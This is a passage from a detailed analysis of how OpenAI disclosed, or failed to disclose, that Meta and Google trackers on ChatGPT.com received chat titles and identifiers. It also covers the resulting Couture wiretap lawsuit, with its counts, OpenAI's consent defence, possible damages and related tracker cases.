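The policy does not name Meta or Google or explain what "limited information" includes. A table in the policy lists the data OpenAI collects and who may receive it. The table leaves out marketing partners, which OpenAI mentions in the paragraph underneath.

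OpenAI gives more detail in a help article called *How We Promote OpenAI on Third-Party Properties*. It tells users, "We do not share your conversations with these marketing partners", and makes the same promise about uploaded documents, images and videos. It then lists what it does share:

- a cookie ID or similar code for the person's browser or device
- their IP address
- a hashed version of their email address or phone number
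- basic facts about their activity, such as whether they signed up for the free plan or visited a page about an OpenAI product.

OpenAI writes that the identifiers "don't show your real life identity", but adds shortly afterwards that partners can match them to a person's account.

The list does not include chat titles or conversation URLs, but the Stony Brook team recorded ChatGPT sending titles to Meta between 6 and 20 May, after the policy changed. The help article is undated but calls the new policy "recently updated", so it may have been online by then. If it was, Meta was receiving data that OpenAI had not told users about. OpenAI may not have known that Meta was receiving titles if the Pixel collected them by default.

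OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), dated 10 September, keeps the wording about marketing partners. Its main additions on advertising are about ads inside ChatGPT. For example, OpenAI now tells people on the free plan and the cheaper paid plan, Go, that it collects information about their "ads history and interests".

### The cookie policy

OpenAI's cookie policy was more specific about which companies had trackers on the site. According to Safna, in December 2025 it listed two Google Analytics cookies, `_ga` and `_ga_8MYC5SEFJ1`, for openai.com and chatgpt.com. She also found marketing cookies from Google, Meta, LinkedIn, Reddit, TikTok and Microsoft.

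OpenAI had at least planned for Meta's cookies four months before late April 2026. This makes it less likely that OpenAI first introduced Meta's tracker in late April, which would have explained why some tests missed it. But a company can list a cookie that it uses on only a few pages, or not at all, so the policy does not show that the Pixel was running on chat pages in 2025.

The later versions show how little a cookie list reveals about what a site is doing. *Cookie Policy* (2026), in a copy archived on 16 August 2026, no longer lists Google Analytics cookies, which fits with OpenAI having removed trackers in May, but it still lists Google's and Meta's marketing cookies. The only cookie it labels "Analytics" is OpenAI's own `__obi`, which Buchodi found OpenAI using in its advertising business, a use the label doesn't suggest.

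These rows are from the undated current version, OpenAI's *Cookie policy*:

| Source | Cookie name | Duration | Purpose | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | `_fbp` | 90 days | Marketing measurement | openai.com, chatgpt.com, ads.openai.com |
| Meta | `fr` | 90 days | Marketing measurement | openai.com, chatgpt.com, ads.openai.com |
| Google | `_gcl_au` | 90 days | Marketing measurement | openai.com, chatgpt.com, ads.openai.com |

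The list does not include `c_user` or `Secure-3PSID`, the Facebook and Google account cookies in the lawyers' captures. The two companies presumably set these cookies when people log in to Facebook or Google, so OpenAI may not have thought of them as cookies on its own site.

OpenAI also defines "cookies" to include pixels and identifiers that it shares in other ways. It could therefore argue that the policy disclosed the Meta Pixel as well as Meta's cookies.

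### Disclosing a cookie and disclosing a chat title

Users can learn from the cookie table that Meta may recognise their browser on ChatGPT.com, but the table has no column for what data the browser sends to Meta while they are there.

Most people could reasonably guess what a shop's website shares with trackers, because they know which products they looked at. To make the same guess about ChatGPT, a user would have to know that the browser tab has a title, that ChatGPT bases the title on their question, and that trackers usually collect page titles. Very few people would put these facts together. A clear disclosure would have been something like "When you open a chat, your browser may send its title to Meta and Google."

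LeakyLM reached a similar conclusion about ChatGPT and the three other services it examined. It found that their privacy policies confirm the use of third-party cookies for analytics and advertising, but "do not clearly state" that conversations reach advertising and tracking services. Dupré was more generous to OpenAI, correctly noting that its policy tells users it collects, stores and shares a range of what they enter. But that policy was only two weeks old when she wrote, and in it OpenAI still promised to share only "limited" information with marketing partners.

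OpenAI told users considerably more about Google than about Meta. Before 30 April, its privacy policy said that web analytics providers might receive personal data, which included prompts, and its cookie policy named Google Analytics. Someone who read both could have inferred that Google might receive information about their chats, but would have expected Google to use it only on OpenAI's behalf.

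Until 30 April, users could learn about the sharing with Meta only from entries in OpenAI's cookie table, and OpenAI's denial of targeted advertising suggested otherwise. After that date, OpenAI disclosed the sharing but promised that it did not include conversations. A person who read everything OpenAI had published would probably have been more confident that Meta did not know the subjects of their chats.

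### Choices by region and plan

OpenAI offered different cookie choices in different regions. OpenAI's *How can I change my cookie settings?* tells users they may be able to choose "depending on your region" and points them to a Cookie Preferences link at the bottom of ChatGPT.com. In regions whose laws require consent, Safna found a banner with "Accept" and "Reject" buttons and separate controls for each category of cookie. Europeans also have a separate privacy policy, OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), whose latest version is dated 24 August.

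For Americans, the older policy text included no way to opt out of targeted advertising, since OpenAI said it did not do any. The new policy came with several:

| User | How to opt out after 30 April 2026 | What the choice covers |
|---|---|---|
| Logged in | Settings > Data Controls > Marketing Privacy | The whole account |
| Logged out | The same setting, or a Your Privacy Choices or Manage Cookies link on some OpenAI sites | One browser |
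| Anyone whose browser supports it | Global Privacy Control, a signal that asks every site not to sell or share the person's data | Wherever the browser sends the signal |

In an email dated 30 April, OpenAI told users that it now shared limited data, such as cookie IDs and email addresses, to promote its products on platforms such as Instagram, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now tracks users for ads by default*. The article also reports that WIRED found the setting for this sharing already switched on for two free accounts, but not for paying users.

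Two accounts are a small sample, but the pattern makes commercial sense. More than 90 percent of ChatGPT's users are on the free plan, according to The Decoder, and they are the people OpenAI most wants to persuade to pay. The pattern also resembles the Madrid result, in which only free accounts sent chat titles to Google Analytics.

OpenAI's email described the sharing as a current practice, but the lawyers' capture shows a hashed email address going to Google on 28 April. If the capture is accurate, at least one American's browser sent this data before OpenAI announced the practice or offered the new setting.

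The Marketing Privacy setting may also have done less than a user would expect. OpenAI writes that the setting blocks sharing "for purposes of targeted advertising", which might not stop a tool OpenAI used for analytics. In the Madrid tests, Google Analytics received chat titles regardless of the user's cookie choices. The published tests do not appear to have covered this setting, so it is unknown whether switching it off stopped the Meta Pixel from sending titles.

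### Ads inside ChatGPT and ads for ChatGPT

OpenAI's promises are easy to misread because it was building its own advertising business during the same months. It began showing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, at first to logged-in American adults on the Free and Go plans, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data* (2026). Within six weeks, the ads were earning at a rate of more than $100 million a year. In late April, OpenAI extended them to people who were not logged in. PPC Land reported that on 5 May, the day Lim sued, OpenAI opened its Ads Manager to all US businesses so that they could buy ads without going through a salesperson.

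When it announced the ads in January, OpenAI promised to "never sell your data to advertisers" and to keep conversations "private from advertisers". PPC Land explains that OpenAI can use the topic of a conversation, past chats and ChatGPT's memory of the user to choose an ad, but gives the advertiser only totals, such as views and clicks.

If somebody asks ChatGPT how to train for a marathon, OpenAI might show them an ad for running shoes beneath the answer. The shoe company pays OpenAI and learns how many people saw the ad, but not who they were or what they asked.

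The Meta Pixel works in the opposite direction, with OpenAI as the advertiser. OpenAI wants the same person to see an ad for a ChatGPT subscription on Instagram. Their browser reports their visit to ChatGPT.com to Meta, and OpenAI pays Meta to show them the ad. If the browser also sends the title "Marathon Training Plan", Meta learns what they asked about, even though no shoe company was involved.

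OpenAI also receives data from the companies that advertise on ChatGPT. If a person sees an ad for shoes and buys them, the shop may report the purchase to OpenAI so that OpenAI can show that the ad worked. In its US privacy policy, OpenAI tells users that it could receive information about such purchases.

| | Ads inside ChatGPT | Ads for ChatGPT on other sites | Purchase reports |
|---|---|---|---|
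| Advertiser | The shoe company | OpenAI | The shoe company |
| Who receives data | The shoe company | Meta or Google | OpenAI |
| What they receive | Total views and clicks | Identifiers and visits, and chat titles in some captures | Purchases |
| Role of the chat | OpenAI uses it to choose the ad | None, according to OpenAI | None needed |

The January promises were about the ads inside ChatGPT. OpenAI could have kept them as worded even if Meta received millions of chat titles, because Meta was selling advertising space to OpenAI, not buying it, and nobody has alleged that Meta paid for the titles. The legal meaning of "sell" is less clear, because California's privacy law also counts some exchanges for benefits other than money as sales.

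The promise in the help article is therefore a better test of OpenAI's honesty, because it covers conversations and concerns marketing partners, which would include Meta. OpenAI could still say that a title is not a conversation, but most people who read the promise would have thought it covered the subject of their chats.

### What OpenAI told the press and researchers

OpenAI repeated the promise to journalists when the policy changed. Its spokesperson Taya Christianson said it was not sharing chat content, according to The Decoder. A spokesperson told Adweek that OpenAI's policy was still not to share "conversations or other private user content with advertisers", and that it shared only limited identifiers, such as cookie or device IDs. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI makes data-sharing official and prepares for EU ad expansion* (2026) quoted that statement on 4 May, the day before Lim sued.

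Neither statement, as reported, mentions chat titles, and the one to Adweek omits the email addresses that OpenAI had mentioned in its email to users. Both could have been sincere, since a spokesperson who asked colleagues what OpenAI had chosen to share might have received an accurate answer that did not include what the Pixel collected by default.

OpenAI said less once the lawsuits began. It did not immediately respond when Dupré asked about Couture's case, and PPC Land found no public response the day after Couture sued. Nor is there any sign that OpenAI replied to researchers. LeakyLM's published timeline records that the team notified data protection authorities and xAI, which did not respond, but lists no contact with OpenAI. Outside court, OpenAI does not appear to have said whether Meta and Google received chat titles, or why it removed the trackers that collected them.

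## The wiretap claims and OpenAI's defence in court

OpenAI's main defence is that Couture agreed to the sharing. In July 2026 and again in August, it asked Judge Huff to dismiss the case, arguing both times that its terms and privacy policy told users their data could go to other companies. If Huff accepts this, all four of Couture's claims fail. Even if she doesn't, each claim has its own problems, and the federal wiretap claim has the most.

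### The four counts

A count is a single legal claim in a lawsuit. Couture can lose on one count and win on another, but to win on any count she has to prove every part of it. This table summarises the counts in the original complaint.

| Count | What Couture has to prove | What her lawyers rely on | Who would benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECPA | Somebody intentionally intercepted the contents of an electronic communication with a device, and no exemption applies | OpenAI embedded code that sent query topics to Meta and Google in real time | The whole class |
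| CIPA, section 631 | Meta or Google tried to learn the contents of a message in transit without everyone's consent, and OpenAI helped | OpenAI installed the code, intending the two companies to learn "some meaning" of users' queries | Californians |
| CIPA, section 632 | Somebody intentionally used an electronic device to eavesdrop on or record a confidential communication without everyone's consent | The trackers recorded sensitive queries that users expected only OpenAI to see | Californians |
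| Invasion of privacy | OpenAI intruded on something users reasonably expected to be private, in a highly offensive way | OpenAI used the trackers to send users' identities together with their private communications | The whole class |

The ECPA and section 631 counts also require a chat title to be "contents", and Couture seems to have the better argument on that point. If she loses it, California's wiretapping law offers another route, because it also restricts pen registers, devices that record who is communicating with whom but not what they say. Her original complaint did not include a pen register claim. Mondaq's *Meta Pixel case survives motion to dismiss* describes a case in which Meta argued that plaintiffs who accuse the Pixel of capturing contents cannot also call it a pen register. The judge rejected this argument and let both claims proceed.

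Timing could be a problem under section 631, because the listener has to read the message, or try to, while it is "in transit" or being sent or received in California. Bursor & Fisher allege that Meta "receives each request" and then "immediately views" its contents. OpenAI could answer that reading a message after receiving it is not interception. Judge Chhabria ruled for the eating disorder company on similar grounds in 2025, but after the parties had gathered evidence about how Meta processes data. A plaintiff needs much less at the start of a case. In June 2026, the judge in the Express Scripts case held that the plaintiff had adequately alleged interception in transit, Bloomberg Government reported. That case closely resembles Couture's because the defendant owned the website.

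Section 632 covers a person who uses a device to eavesdrop or record but, unlike section 631, does not mention people who help. In the section 632 count, Couture's lawyers write that Meta and Google "eavesdropped and/or recorded" the communications, but not that OpenAI did. To hold OpenAI liable under this section, they would have to argue that installing the trackers amounted to using them, or that the general rules on helping someone commit an offence apply.

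The plaintiffs also have to show that the chats were "confidential", meaning that the circumstances suggested someone in the conversation wanted it to stay between the participants. Californian courts have often doubted that online messages qualify, because the recipient automatically has a written copy and can easily share it. ChatGPT users know that OpenAI keeps a copy of their chats, since the site lists them, but that doesn't mean they expect Meta to have one.

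The privacy count depends most on how sensitive the information was. Californian courts have treated some collection of customer data for marketing as "routine commercial behavior", which is not offensive enough to sue over. MLex reports that OpenAI called the tracking tools "ubiquitous" and accused Couture of trying to present them as eavesdropping tools. OpenAI's point about how common the tools are probably helps it most on this count, because a tracker's use on millions of websites is relevant to whether using it is shocking, but not to whether Meta intercepted a message.

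### Passages about patients

Parts of the complaint seem to come from lawsuits against hospitals or other medical businesses. Paragraph 116 is supposed to introduce section 632, but it begins by citing California's Confidentiality of Medical Information Act, a medical records law under which Couture makes no claim. The two citations run together, making the sentence ungrammatical. In paragraph 127, the lawyers write that users have an interest in protecting their "protected health information", a term from medical privacy law.

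Lawyers often reuse text from earlier cases, and a judge would normally ignore a stray citation, but paragraph 131 matters more. It explains that the invasion of privacy was serious because it "related to patients' private communications", though ChatGPT's users are not OpenAI's patients. The next sentence adds only that the conduct was an "egregious breach" of social norms, so the original complaint never properly explains why sending a ChatGPT title to Meta is highly offensive.

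The lawyers make a similar slip in the ECPA count. They write that users did not expect OpenAI to "sell their data to dozens of parties", but they name only two recipients, Meta and Google, and do not describe a sale to either. Couture has since replaced this complaint, so her lawyers may have corrected these passages.

### How a company can be liable for its own conversations

OpenAI was one side of every chat, unlike the outsider people usually think of as a wiretapper, and it had to receive a question to answer it. Federal and California law treat this situation very differently.

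Under ECPA, intercepting a conversation is normally legal if one party to it consents. A shop, for example, can record a customer's phone call or let somebody else listen without telling the customer. OpenAI was a party to the chats and chose to install the trackers, so its consent would ordinarily protect both it and Meta.

California requires everyone on a call to consent. If a shop lets an advertising company listen to a customer's call, the advertising company breaks section 631 unless the customer has agreed too. Section 631 also applies to anyone who "aids, agrees with, employs, or conspires with" the eavesdropper, so the shop can be liable even though it is not eavesdropping on its own call. Couture can therefore sue OpenAI without suing Meta or Google, although she still has to prove that those two companies acted unlawfully.

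*In re Facebook Internet Tracking Litigation*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2020, supports the plaintiff on this point. Facebook's code on other companies' websites made visitors' browsers send Facebook copies of their page requests, even when the visitors had logged out of Facebook. Facebook argued that it could not have intercepted these copies because the browser had addressed them to Facebook. The court held that a company does not become a party to a communication by secretly having the browser duplicate it, and it revived the wiretap and privacy claims.

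Couture's lawyers cite the decision and closely follow its reasoning when they describe a browser that "secretly and contemporaneously" duplicates a communication. The decision supports treating Meta as an outsider to a ChatGPT conversation. It is much less relevant to OpenAI, because the defendant in that case was the company that received the data, not the owners of the websites.

OpenAI can also argue that a tracker is a tool it uses. In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), a federal judge in San Francisco compared a company that recorded visitors' activity for a website to the maker of a tape recorder, reasoning that the website had used the recorder on its own conversation and no outsider had listened. Another judge in the same court took a stricter view in *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023), asking whether the recording company was able to use the data for its own purposes, even if it had not done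 so.

Under either approach, Couture's claim about Meta looks stronger than her claim about Google Analytics. Meta openly uses Pixel data to improve its advertising, while Google describes itself as a service provider for some of the data it receives through Analytics. Couture's lawyers do not distinguish between the two products and allege that both companies used the data for their "own purposes".

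The lawyers also allege that OpenAI *intended* to help Meta and Google learn what users were asking. Intent would be hard to prove if the trackers collected page titles by default and nobody at OpenAI noticed. A judge would probably accept the allegation for now, but employees' emails and the settings of OpenAI's advertising accounts could be decisive later.

### The exception for crimes and torts

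OpenAI's own consent would normally defeat the ECPA claim, so Couture needs the exception for communications intercepted "for the purpose of committing any criminal or tortious act". A tort is a wrong, such as trespass or defamation, for which the victim can sue. Under this exception, a man who secretly records a call to blackmail the other person cannot defend himself by saying he was part of the conversation.

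The lawyers say that OpenAI's purpose was to violate CIPA and invade users' privacy. This is close to circular, because if the wrongful act is the interception itself, the federal rule allowing one party to consent would not protect any interception that is illegal in California, and would mean very little there. Judges therefore usually look for a second wrongful act that the interception was meant to make possible.

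Couture's lawyers find one in *Brown v. Google* (2021), in which Google's code on other websites allegedly kept collecting data about people who browsed in Chrome's Incognito mode. Judge Lucy Koh refused to dismiss the case. She held that adding the data to profiles Google already had was a "further use" of it, separate from collecting it, and that this could violate state privacy law.

The lawyers make the same argument about ChatGPT, alleging that Meta and Google added what they received to their advertising data. However, Google was the defendant in *Brown* and had allegedly built the profiles itself, whereas OpenAI did not add anything to a Facebook profile. Couture would have to show that OpenAI wanted Meta to add the data, or persuade Huff that Meta's purpose is what matters.

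Other judges have read the exception more narrowly. In *In re Meta Pixel Healthcare Litigation* (2022), Judge William Orrick noted that several courts in his district had refused to apply the exception when a company mainly wanted to make money and was not trying to harm anyone. OpenAI's motive would fit that description if it installed the Pixel to sell more subscriptions.

The two other decisions the lawyers cite involved Walgreens, a pharmacy chain, and LMND Medical Group, a medical company. Plaintiffs have an advantage in such cases because federal law makes it a crime for a healthcare provider to disclose patients' information without permission, and that disclosure supplies the separate wrongful act. The law does not generally apply to consumer chatbots, so someone who types the same symptoms into a hospital's website and into ChatGPT may have a federal wiretap claim only against the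 hospital.

ECPA presents another obstacle. Couture's lawyers allege that OpenAI either intercepted the chats or "procured" somebody else to do it, but in *Kirch v. Embarq Management* (2012) the federal appeals court in Denver held that people can sue only the party that did the intercepting. In that case, which had fairly similar facts, an internet provider had let an advertising company install a device on the provider's network to study what customers looked at online, and the provider won. The decision does not bind Huff, but OpenAI could ask her to follow it.

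### The class and the money

The proposed class covers "all persons" whose data reached third parties "during the class period", but the lawyers never say when that period begins or ends. In the complaint's opening paragraph, they describe the case as being for residents of the United States, but the formal class definition has no such limit.

The missing dates could matter a great deal because people normally have one year to sue under CIPA and two under ECPA, although those periods may start later if they could not have known about the interception. A Californian whose only sensitive chats were in January 2025 might be too late for a CIPA claim in a lawsuit filed in May 2026.

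Couture's lawyers say records held by OpenAI, Meta and Google would make class members easy to identify. This is plausible for someone with a ChatGPT account and a Facebook cookie, but less so for someone who used ChatGPT without logging in and had no Facebook account. OpenAI could also argue that the class members differ too much, since what reached Meta depended on each person's browser, settings and chats.

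Recent decisions on this point differ. Law360's *Meta Users Win Class Cert. In Pixel Healthcare Data Suit* reports that a federal judge in California certified four classes of Facebook users whose health information Meta had allegedly collected from healthcare websites. The judge rejected Meta's argument that individual questions would dominate the case. Unlike Couture's class, those classes consisted entirely of Facebook users. Law360's *Google Can't Ditch Most Chrome Privacy Claims* reports that plaintiffs in a long-running case about Chrome's data collection failed to get a class certified. They continued with individual claims, most of which survived a motion to dismiss in 2026.

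Class certification matters because damages that are modest for one person would be very large for a million. Under CIPA, Couture seeks $5,000 per violation or three times the actual damages, whichever is greater. CIPA does not require proof of financial loss. Under ECPA, her lawyers ask for "$10,000 or $100 per day for each violation", which PPC Land repeated. The law provides for the greater of $10,000 or $100 for each day of violation, so the daily rate matters only after 100 days. It does not multiply the $10,000 by the number of intercepted messages.

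Suppose the Californian subclass has one million members and a court finds one CIPA violation for each of them:

1,000,000 people × $5,000 = $5 billion

The number one million is an assumption, because the lawyers estimate that the whole class has "millions" of members but give no figure for California. If the court treated every transmitted title as a separate violation and each person had sent 20, the total would be $100 billion.

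No company is likely to pay anything close to this amount. Courts can reduce a total that is grossly out of proportion to the harm, and under ECPA a judge "may" award the statutory amount but doesn't have to. Most such cases settle. Facebook settled the *Internet Tracking* case for $90 million, which was less than a dollar for each of the more than 100 million class members. The theoretical total is mainly useful as a threat, since even a small chance of losing $5 billion is a good reason to settle.

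Couture also asks for punitive damages, legal fees and a court order to stop the sharing. The order matters less now that OpenAI has removed the trackers that collected chat titles, but her lawyers complain that Meta and Google still have the data.

### Two motions and a rewritten complaint

OpenAI filed its first motion to dismiss in mid-July 2026. It argued that by typing prompts or creating an account, Couture had agreed that "information about her use of ChatGPT, including her query topics" would go to third parties, according to the passage quoted in Marketing Edge's *OpenAI seeks dismissal of privacy suit as trust battle intensifies*. OpenAI also relied on the part of its policy about vendors and service providers and asked for a hearing on 5 October, according to Drecksler (2026), *OpenAI asks a federal judge to toss a ChatGPT user’s privacy suit*.

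A motion to dismiss takes the alleged facts as true, so OpenAI could use Couture's phrase "query topics" without admitting that it sent them. Still, OpenAI's reported argument was about permission, and the coverage does not mention any claim by OpenAI that chat titles stayed on its own servers, though a motion to dismiss would be the wrong place to make one.

Couture amended her complaint before Huff ruled on the motion. Federal rules let a plaintiff do this once without the judge's permission, within 21 days of such a motion. An amended complaint replaces the original, so Huff no longer needed to decide whether the first version was legally sufficient.

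According to *OpenAI asks a judge to toss an amended ChatGPT privacy suit* (Drecksler, 2026), Couture's amended complaint alleges that OpenAI encourages people to tell ChatGPT things they would otherwise tell only a doctor or a close friend. To support this, she cites OpenAI's own publicity. In a January report, OpenAI called ChatGPT a "healthcare ally" that 40 million people consult every day, and a June report said that 200 million people a month ask it about their finances.

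This sensibly fills a gap in the original complaint, which never explained why disclosing ChatGPT queries was serious, except by referring to patients. If OpenAI invites people to discuss their health, it is harder for the company to argue that their questions are no more private than clicks in an online shop. The number of people who ask about illness or debt also suggests that some of the titles Meta received were probably about those subjects.

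These figures count people who asked questions, who may live anywhere in the world. They do not show how many titles reached Meta or what happened to Couture. A judge could accept that millions of people confide in ChatGPT and still want to know what Couture typed. A lack of such detail can get a case dismissed. Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now* reports that in 2026 a Californian federal judge dismissed a case about Google's AI assistant, Gemini, because the plaintiffs had not been specific enough about what data Google accessed. The judge let them try again, which is common when the problem is missing detail.

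OpenAI filed its second motion on 19 August. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) quotes OpenAI's argument that Couture had accepted terms and a policy that "expressly inform users" that data about their use of ChatGPT, including what they type, may go to other companies. In response to the new material about health and money, OpenAI said that its policy makes no exception for any subject, as Drecksler reports. It also argued that Couture had consented through Facebook's and Google's terms, because she says she uses both.

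Huff tentatively scheduled a hearing for 2 November, though judges in San Diego can cancel a hearing and decide a motion from the written arguments. Press coverage of the case seems to stop in August, so it is unclear whether the hearing took place or whether she has ruled. The court's docket would show both.

### Did Couture consent?

Consent is a defence, so OpenAI normally has to prove it. To win on consent this early, it has to show from the complaint and its own policies that no reasonable reading would support Couture. OpenAI argues that she accepted its policy, that the policy covered what happened, and that Facebook's and Google's terms would establish consent even if its own policy did not.

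#### Accepting the policy

Agreeing to terms online usually requires a reasonably conspicuous notice and some action that shows agreement. Clicking a sign-up button beneath a sentence such as "By signing up, you agree to our terms" often qualifies. It is less clear whether typing a question into a box with small print nearby does.

Couture alleges in her original complaint that she visited ChatGPT.com and entered queries, but does not say that she had a ChatGPT account. This may be why OpenAI wrote that she consented by entering prompts "and/or" creating an account. If she had one, OpenAI's records should show when she created it and what the sign-up page looked like. If she did not, OpenAI has to rely on the weaker argument that she consented by entering prompts, and Google could not have received a hashed email from her login.

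Judges have recently disagreed about whether sign-up pages give users enough notice of a company's terms. Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says* reports a judge's finding that neither the sign-up screen nor the chat screen of Grok, xAI's chatbot, gave clear enough notice. That dispute was about where a user could sue, not about consent to data sharing, and it depended on how Grok's screens looked. But a user who has not accepted a company's terms for one purpose has probably not accepted them for another.

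Meta had more success in a case about voice recordings. According to Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'*, the judge dismissed the case because the plaintiff had agreed to Meta's use of his data when he signed up. Couture's case differs in an important way, because the plaintiff in the Meta case had agreed to let Meta use data on its own platforms, whereas OpenAI allegedly gave its users' data to other companies.

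#### What the policy covered

OpenAI is right that its policy did not exclude questions about health. A user who agrees to let a vendor process their prompts has agreed to this whatever the prompts are about, including cancer. A company that stores ChatGPT's data will store some medical questions, and it would be odd if every user who mentioned an illness could sue OpenAI for using that company.

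This addresses the subject of the chats, but the more important question is who received them and why. Before 30 April 2026, the policy said that service providers would handle data only on OpenAI's instructions, and OpenAI denied using personal data for targeted advertising. A reader could have agreed to all of this without agreeing to let Meta add a chat title to its own advertising data. It also would not have been easy to find out which companies were involved. Knowing Machines' *When I use GenAI products like ChatGPT, can they collect my data?* notes that an earlier version of the policy mentioned "vendors and service providers" without giving details.

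The policy that replaced it allows some sharing with marketing partners that are not service providers, but OpenAI promised not to share conversations with them. OpenAI still has to explain why Meta could use the data for itself if it calls Meta a service provider, or why a chat title was not part of a conversation if it calls Meta a marketing partner. The new policy also came too late for Couture's 2025 chats, because the Ninth Circuit held in *Javier* (2022), an unpublished decision, that CIPA requires consent before the recording.

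Couture's best precedent is probably *Calhoun v. Google*, a 2024 Ninth Circuit decision. Google's general privacy policy disclosed that it collected browsing data, but a separate notice for Chrome suggested that the browser would not send Google certain personal information unless the user turned on the sync feature. A judge had ruled that the general policy was enough. The appeals court sent the case back, holding that the question was whether a reasonable user who read the documents would think they were agreeing to the practice. Law360's report on the surviving Chrome claims appears to concern the same litigation.

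OpenAI's documents similarly combine broad permission with specific reassurance. In *Internet Tracking* too, the Ninth Circuit gave weight to how Facebook had led people to expect that it would not collect their data after they logged out. Both decisions make it difficult for Huff to rule for OpenAI based on one sentence about vendors without considering what OpenAI wrote about advertising.

The argument is more convincing for Google Analytics, which OpenAI's older policies disclosed more clearly than the sharing with Meta. If Google used the titles only to produce statistics for OpenAI, Couture may well have agreed to it. OpenAI could therefore win on part of the Google claim and lose on the Meta claim.

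#### Facebook's and Google's terms

OpenAI's argument about Facebook and Google has some support in an earlier case. Meta tells Facebook users that other websites send it information about what they do there. In *Smith v. Facebook* (2018), people had visited the websites of cancer charities and hospitals that carried Facebook's code. The Ninth Circuit held that they had consented to the data collection by accepting Facebook's terms, even though the pages were about cancer, because a reasonable person would have understood that Facebook collects data from other sites and uses it for advertising.

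That decision is unpublished, so it does not bind Huff, and later judges have been less willing to follow it. In the *Meta Pixel Healthcare* case, Orrick doubted that Meta's general terms told people it would receive health information from their own medical providers. Couture can similarly argue that a Facebook user who knows that shops report visits to Meta might not guess that a chatbot would report a summary of their question.

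She could also point out that OpenAI had told its users it did not use their data for targeted advertising. A person who had read both companies' documents would have expected Facebook to receive data from many websites, but might reasonably have thought ChatGPT.com was not one of them. The argument also does not cover class members without a Facebook or Google account.

Consent does not look like a strong enough reason to dismiss the whole case at this stage. It could still narrow the case, and it could be a serious obstacle to certifying a class, because users signed up at different times and saw different screens and policies.

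### The Perplexity and Flo Health cases

A man sued Perplexity on 31 March 2026 over its use of Meta and Google trackers, and named both companies as defendants. He alleged that the trackers gave Meta and Google full access to users' conversations as soon as somebody logged in, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Machine Accused of Sharing Data With Meta, Google* (2026). This accusation is broader than Couture's evidence supports for ChatGPT. The *Internet Tracking* decision would have applied fairly directly to Meta and Google, but he dropped the case on 1 May, before it could produce a useful ruling on chatbots.

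The case about Flo, an app for tracking periods and pregnancy, got as far as a jury verdict. Users alleged that Flo had installed code from Meta and Google that reported what they did in the app. Google and Flo settled, but Meta did not. In August 2025, a federal jury in San Francisco found that Meta had used an electronic device to eavesdrop on or record users' communications without their consent, in violation of section 632. Meta said it disagreed with the verdict.

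The verdict is encouraging for Couture because it concerned the same section of CIPA and similar data. Flo's code sent Meta short labels for what a user did, such as `R_PREGNANCY_WEEK_CHOSEN`, instead of everything the user entered. A ChatGPT title can be just as revealing. The jury also treated ordinary tracking software as a recording device and was not persuaded that users had agreed to it.

Flo's users had a much simpler argument about sensitivity, however, because almost everything in a period tracker is about health. The jury also decided only whether Meta was liable for what it recorded. Flo, which like OpenAI had put the code into its own product, settled before the jury reached a verdict.
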